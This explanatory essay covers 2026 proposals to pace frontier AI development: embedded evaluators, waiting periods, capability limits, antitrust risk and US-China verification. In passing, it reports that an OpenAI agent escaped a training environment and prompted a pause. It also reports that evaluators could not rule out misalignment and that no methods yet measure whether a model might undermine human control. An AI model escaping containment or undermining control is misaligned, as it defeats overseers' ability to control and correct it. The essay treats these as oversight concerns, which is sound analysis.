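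GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Even at a quarterly pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would release about five major models between reports.

Evaluators can reply that they do not start again with each model. They can follow training as it happens, and METR's October assessment shows that they can publish within weeks. More staff would help them read the records faster, but they would still lack a reliable test to apply to those records. Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation at OpenAI, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, which makes it hard to put a confident limit on the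 risk even a few months ahead.

A developer can deal with this by delaying the next stage of training until the evaluators have an answer. The assessment would then arrive in time to matter, but it would now slow development, and a developer that waited alone would give up part of its lead.

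## Slowing down together

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capability rises, without halting development, so that safety work and assessment can keep up. The reasoning is that if all developers slow down together, none falls behind the others. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones.

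### From a request for brakes to a speed limit

The 2026 debate began in earnest on 4 June, when Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years before, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. METR later found that AI was roughly doubling the speed of Anthropic's research, a smaller increase than in code output.

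Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The legal site Lawfare quotes one leading company as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

In late July, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. He also said OpenAI had helped to word "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had just signed. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide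 progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

Amodei did so on 12 September, in the essay that also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order: each company admits evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

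On 30 November Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Outsiders would test the models, embedded evaluators would check the companies' safety practices, and the government could block a release or an internal training run. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new and significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

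Amodei had considered limiting the overall pace either by capping the computing power that companies spend on capability research or by blocking models that reach a given level of ability without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making models safer, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Parekh, a technology commentator, thinks this approach and the power to block training together amount to "something close to a license to train". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers the cap. Officials can count computing power, but judging whether safeguards match a model's abilities depends on tests that don't yet exist for some dangers.

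OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Amodei's. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want developers to adopt shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer must show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal does not include a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

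OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. If a model gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Developers could compare scores only if they used the same text and none had trained on it. Perplexity is also a poor measure of the skills a model gains from later practice on tasks.

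### What a fortnight's wait does

Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter waiting period. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for capability research. It also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, and will delay the run further if it is not satisfied with its security by then.

Research continues during the wait, using the previous model. If the new model would make researchers 20% faster, 14 days of work without it equals 11.7 days with it, so the wait sets them back 2.3 days. The delay would be seven days if the new model doubled their speed, and 12.6 days if it made them ten times as fast. The wait therefore slows research only slightly today, but its effect grows as AI takes over more of the work.

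The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, has modeled the overall effect of waiting. In its model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every small improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing a single training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime. These are central estimates within wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

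### The replies

Altman backed Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards, but warned against both concentrating AI in a few hands and losing control of it. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping. Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei, according to an Associated Press report cited in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

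President Trump allowed for guardrails but told reporters on 13 September that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". On 29 September he signed the White House Accord, which does not limit the pace of AI development.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought it necessary, and to stop asking for anything in return. He argues that product liability should discipline developers, without a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in an interview (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

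Amodei argues that companies should remain liable even when they comply with safety laws, but that liability is not enough. Lawsuits come after the harm is done, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Liability therefore works better for harm from a faulty hiring tool than for harm from an engineered pandemic.

Parekh writes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has opposed Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. In 2025 Huang said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that developers who want safety should work in the open. Nvidia also has a financial stake in how governments pace AI, because a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for its chips, while a limit on capability would not.

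### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose the front-runner is L months ahead and wants to keep a reserve of at least R months. Let s be its pace while it slows down and v its rival's pace, where 1 means one month of normal progress per month. The lead then shrinks by v − s each month, so the front-runner can keep its slower pace for

(L − R)/(v − s) months

The table shows the result for a two-month reserve. In the last column, copying lets the rival progress one and a half times as fast as normal.

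| Lead | Stop completely, v = 1 | Half speed, v = 1 | Stop completely, v = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months | 0.7 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 8 months | 2.7 months |
| 9 months | 7 months | 14 months | 4.7 months |

With a six-month lead and a rival working at normal speed, the front-runner gives up four months of progress whether it stops for four months or works at half speed for eight. Half speed suits slow studies better because it gives them more time for the same loss of progress. In the table, only a nine-month lead at half speed allows enough time for another finding like the one on young workers' jobs, which took about 12.5 months. Most estimates of America's lead over China are between three and nine months, and the leading American companies are much closer to each other than that.

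If the front-runner slows its releases, a rival's copying may slow too. But if the rival's spies steal the newest model, the front-runner's lead nearly vanishes that day, although the rival may still lack the chips and skill to build the next one.

A delay can therefore protect a lead as well as shorten it. Six weeks is a quarter of a six-month lead, so counting only the effect on the lead, the delay makes up for the lost time if the security work done in those weeks lowers the chance of losing the whole lead by 25 percentage points. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Most of them were presumably too small to let anyone steal a model, so the reduction in risk could be well below 25 percentage points.

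The reserve is the least certain number in the formula. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. He adds that manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also decide how powerful a country is. The United States can give up nearly all of its lead if being a few weeks ahead is worth little in practice, but even a two-month reserve may be too small if a small lead could grow quickly through self-improvement.

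### One company acting alone

Anthropic can observe its 14-day wait without anyone else's consent, but outsiders have to be able to check it, which would require seeing who used the new model and for what. The wait bars using the model for capability research but allows safety research, and some tasks, such as making training code run faster, serve both. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, so it could avoid some of the waits by improving its models in many steps too small to count. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any such promise, and METR's team at Anthropic is in a position to examine the usage records.

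The main obstacle is that waiting puts a company at a disadvantage. The Straits Times links the gap between the 14 days that Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 it recommends to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic's shares, which it had listed earlier in November, were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not immediately punish the company, though other news may have moved the price.

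OpenAI also acted alone in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. It says it did so "at a real competitive cost". These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while. But in Gan's model of the race, one developer's restraint reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

### Companies in allied countries

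A shared limit requires companies to measure their models the same way and to reveal how capable their unreleased models are. They would be reluctant to show this to each other, so a government agency or a team of evaluators would have to collect the results and keep the methods behind them secret.

American law makes it risky for AI companies even to discuss slowing down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. On 18 September four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, as Stan (2026) describes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

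The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies understood the legal risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

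The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but sincere concern may be a poor defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and the court rejected the argument. The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed, and executives who endorse the same idea in public have not necessarily made one. Even a failed suit can lead lawyers to advise companies against further meetings. A Lawfare contributor had argued in March that uncertainty about antitrust law, both real and perceived, discourages companies from cooperating on safety.

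Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks that would not need one. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption drafted too broadly could let the companies discuss prices or divide up customers. A statute limiting the pace of development would avoid most of this problem, because companies that each obey the law are not conspiring with each other. It would also bind companies that did not want to join the talks.

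No such statute exists, and the White House Accord lets the companies set their own pace. An American law would not bind developers abroad, and Amodei intends his principles for other countries and American states as well. He wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, which puts him at odds with Trump's efforts to override state laws.

### The United States and China

An agreement with China would have to cover what the largest data centres in both countries are doing. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use fairly easily. Finding out whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers would be harder, and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell might learn valuable methods.

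Nolan reports that some experts suggest a deal like those on nuclear weapons. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Rivals who deeply distrusted each other accepted something similar to embedded evaluators. But trained models would be harder to track than missiles, because a model fits on a few disks while a missile fills a railway wagon. The signatories of the July petition were right that the tools for pacing do not exist yet, and verification would take the longest to build.

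The two governments have started cooperating on less demanding matters. Their officials held a first formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, around the time of a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds.

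Distrust blocks anything stronger. Trump wants to keep the American lead, and a freeze at present levels would require China to accept second place. Amodei would keep strict chip export controls while negotiating. The controls give the United States more time to slow down and give China something to bargain for, but they also support China's suspicion that governance is a way to hold it back. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the American lead is already large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland disagrees because he believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead.

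### Who gains, and who might cheat

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked for a slowdown. At the time, it was preparing to sell shares and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion.

Whether the leading company gains from a slowdown depends on the rule. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company in second place can keep using its newest model while the leader waits, and the gap narrows. A ceiling on capability would let followers catch up and then hold every company at the same level. The leader would lose its technical advantage but could keep the customers and capital it had already gained, so for a company about to sell shares, a ceiling is probably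 better than a waiting period.

Smaller companies worry instead that the rules will eventually cover them too. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, predicting that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier models. California's threshold is ten times as high. Lawmakers could keep the rule and meet this objection by raising the threshold as training becomes cheaper.

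Legislators should write the terms, to address suspicions about the companies' motives. Amodei's plan partly does this by giving an agency the power to stop a training run, while OpenAI's leaves more to the companies. OpenAI also argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, which is a fair reason to keep any agreement between companies narrow.

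Rivals may also cheat. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer slowing down together but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. How much a cheat can gain depends on how soon others notice. If everyone has agreed to work at half speed and one developer secretly works at full speed, it gains half a month of progress for every month it goes undetected. If inspectors catch it within a month, it gains about two weeks. If they take a year, it gains six months, which equals the American lead on a mid-range estimate. AI that improves itself would increase these gains, so inspectors have to detect cheating sooner when progress is faster.

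Slowing down also delays benefits. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The delay would be shorter for treatments that existing models can help to find, because those models would stay in use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that companies could use the computing power freed by a slowdown to serve more customers. But nobody can tell in advance which patients will need a treatment that depends on a better model.

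### Those who want development to stop

Some critics think all of this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he compared Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he revised that to 85. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days at most.

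Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a long slowdown. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in a race that raises other companies to it.

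Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. He and his critics differ mainly over how long alignment research needs. Amodei expects that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland does not think researchers are that close to knowing how to align AI far more capable than people. METR's reviewers could not rule out misalignment even in the models of July 2026, which supports Lifland's caution. But a unilateral pause would use up the American lead within months, and it would help only if China responded or researchers made unusually good use of those months.

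### What the time would be used for

Amodei counts serious economic disruption among AI's risks and thinks the public needs more time to deliberate. Altman has said that pacing may be necessary to give society "enough time" to "harden" against new capabilities. Both statements suggest that slowing down would help with more than technical safety.

The proposed rules are narrower, and none would require a developer to wait for evidence about hiring, benefit claims or the mental health of chatbot users. A developer would pass Amodei's thresholds by making its models safe and secure enough, and the government's tests would cover biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. OpenAI's first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Anthropic used its own delay to move staff to security and monitoring.

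The waiting period does even less for societal assessment, because it restricts what a new model may do inside the company, not when the company may sell it. Employers and patients could still get new models just as soon. If companies used their spare computing power to serve more customers, AI might spread through workplaces faster while its capability rose more slowly. The AI Futures Project suggests the government could require companies to use a share of their computing power for safety research, but economists studying employment need records and access more than computing power.

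A slower pace would still help those economists. If Anthropic released an Opus model every four months instead of every two, a study lasting 12.5 months would span three models instead of six, and more people would still be using the tools it described. But by Lifland's estimate, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by less than half the time such a study takes.

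Lawmakers could add a condition to the thresholds so that some of the time goes to studying AI's effects on jobs, decisions and health. Before training a more capable model, a developer would have to give independent researchers protected access to records of how people use its existing models. Developers already hold these records, so meeting the condition need not take long, and the researchers could study the records during the safety tests.
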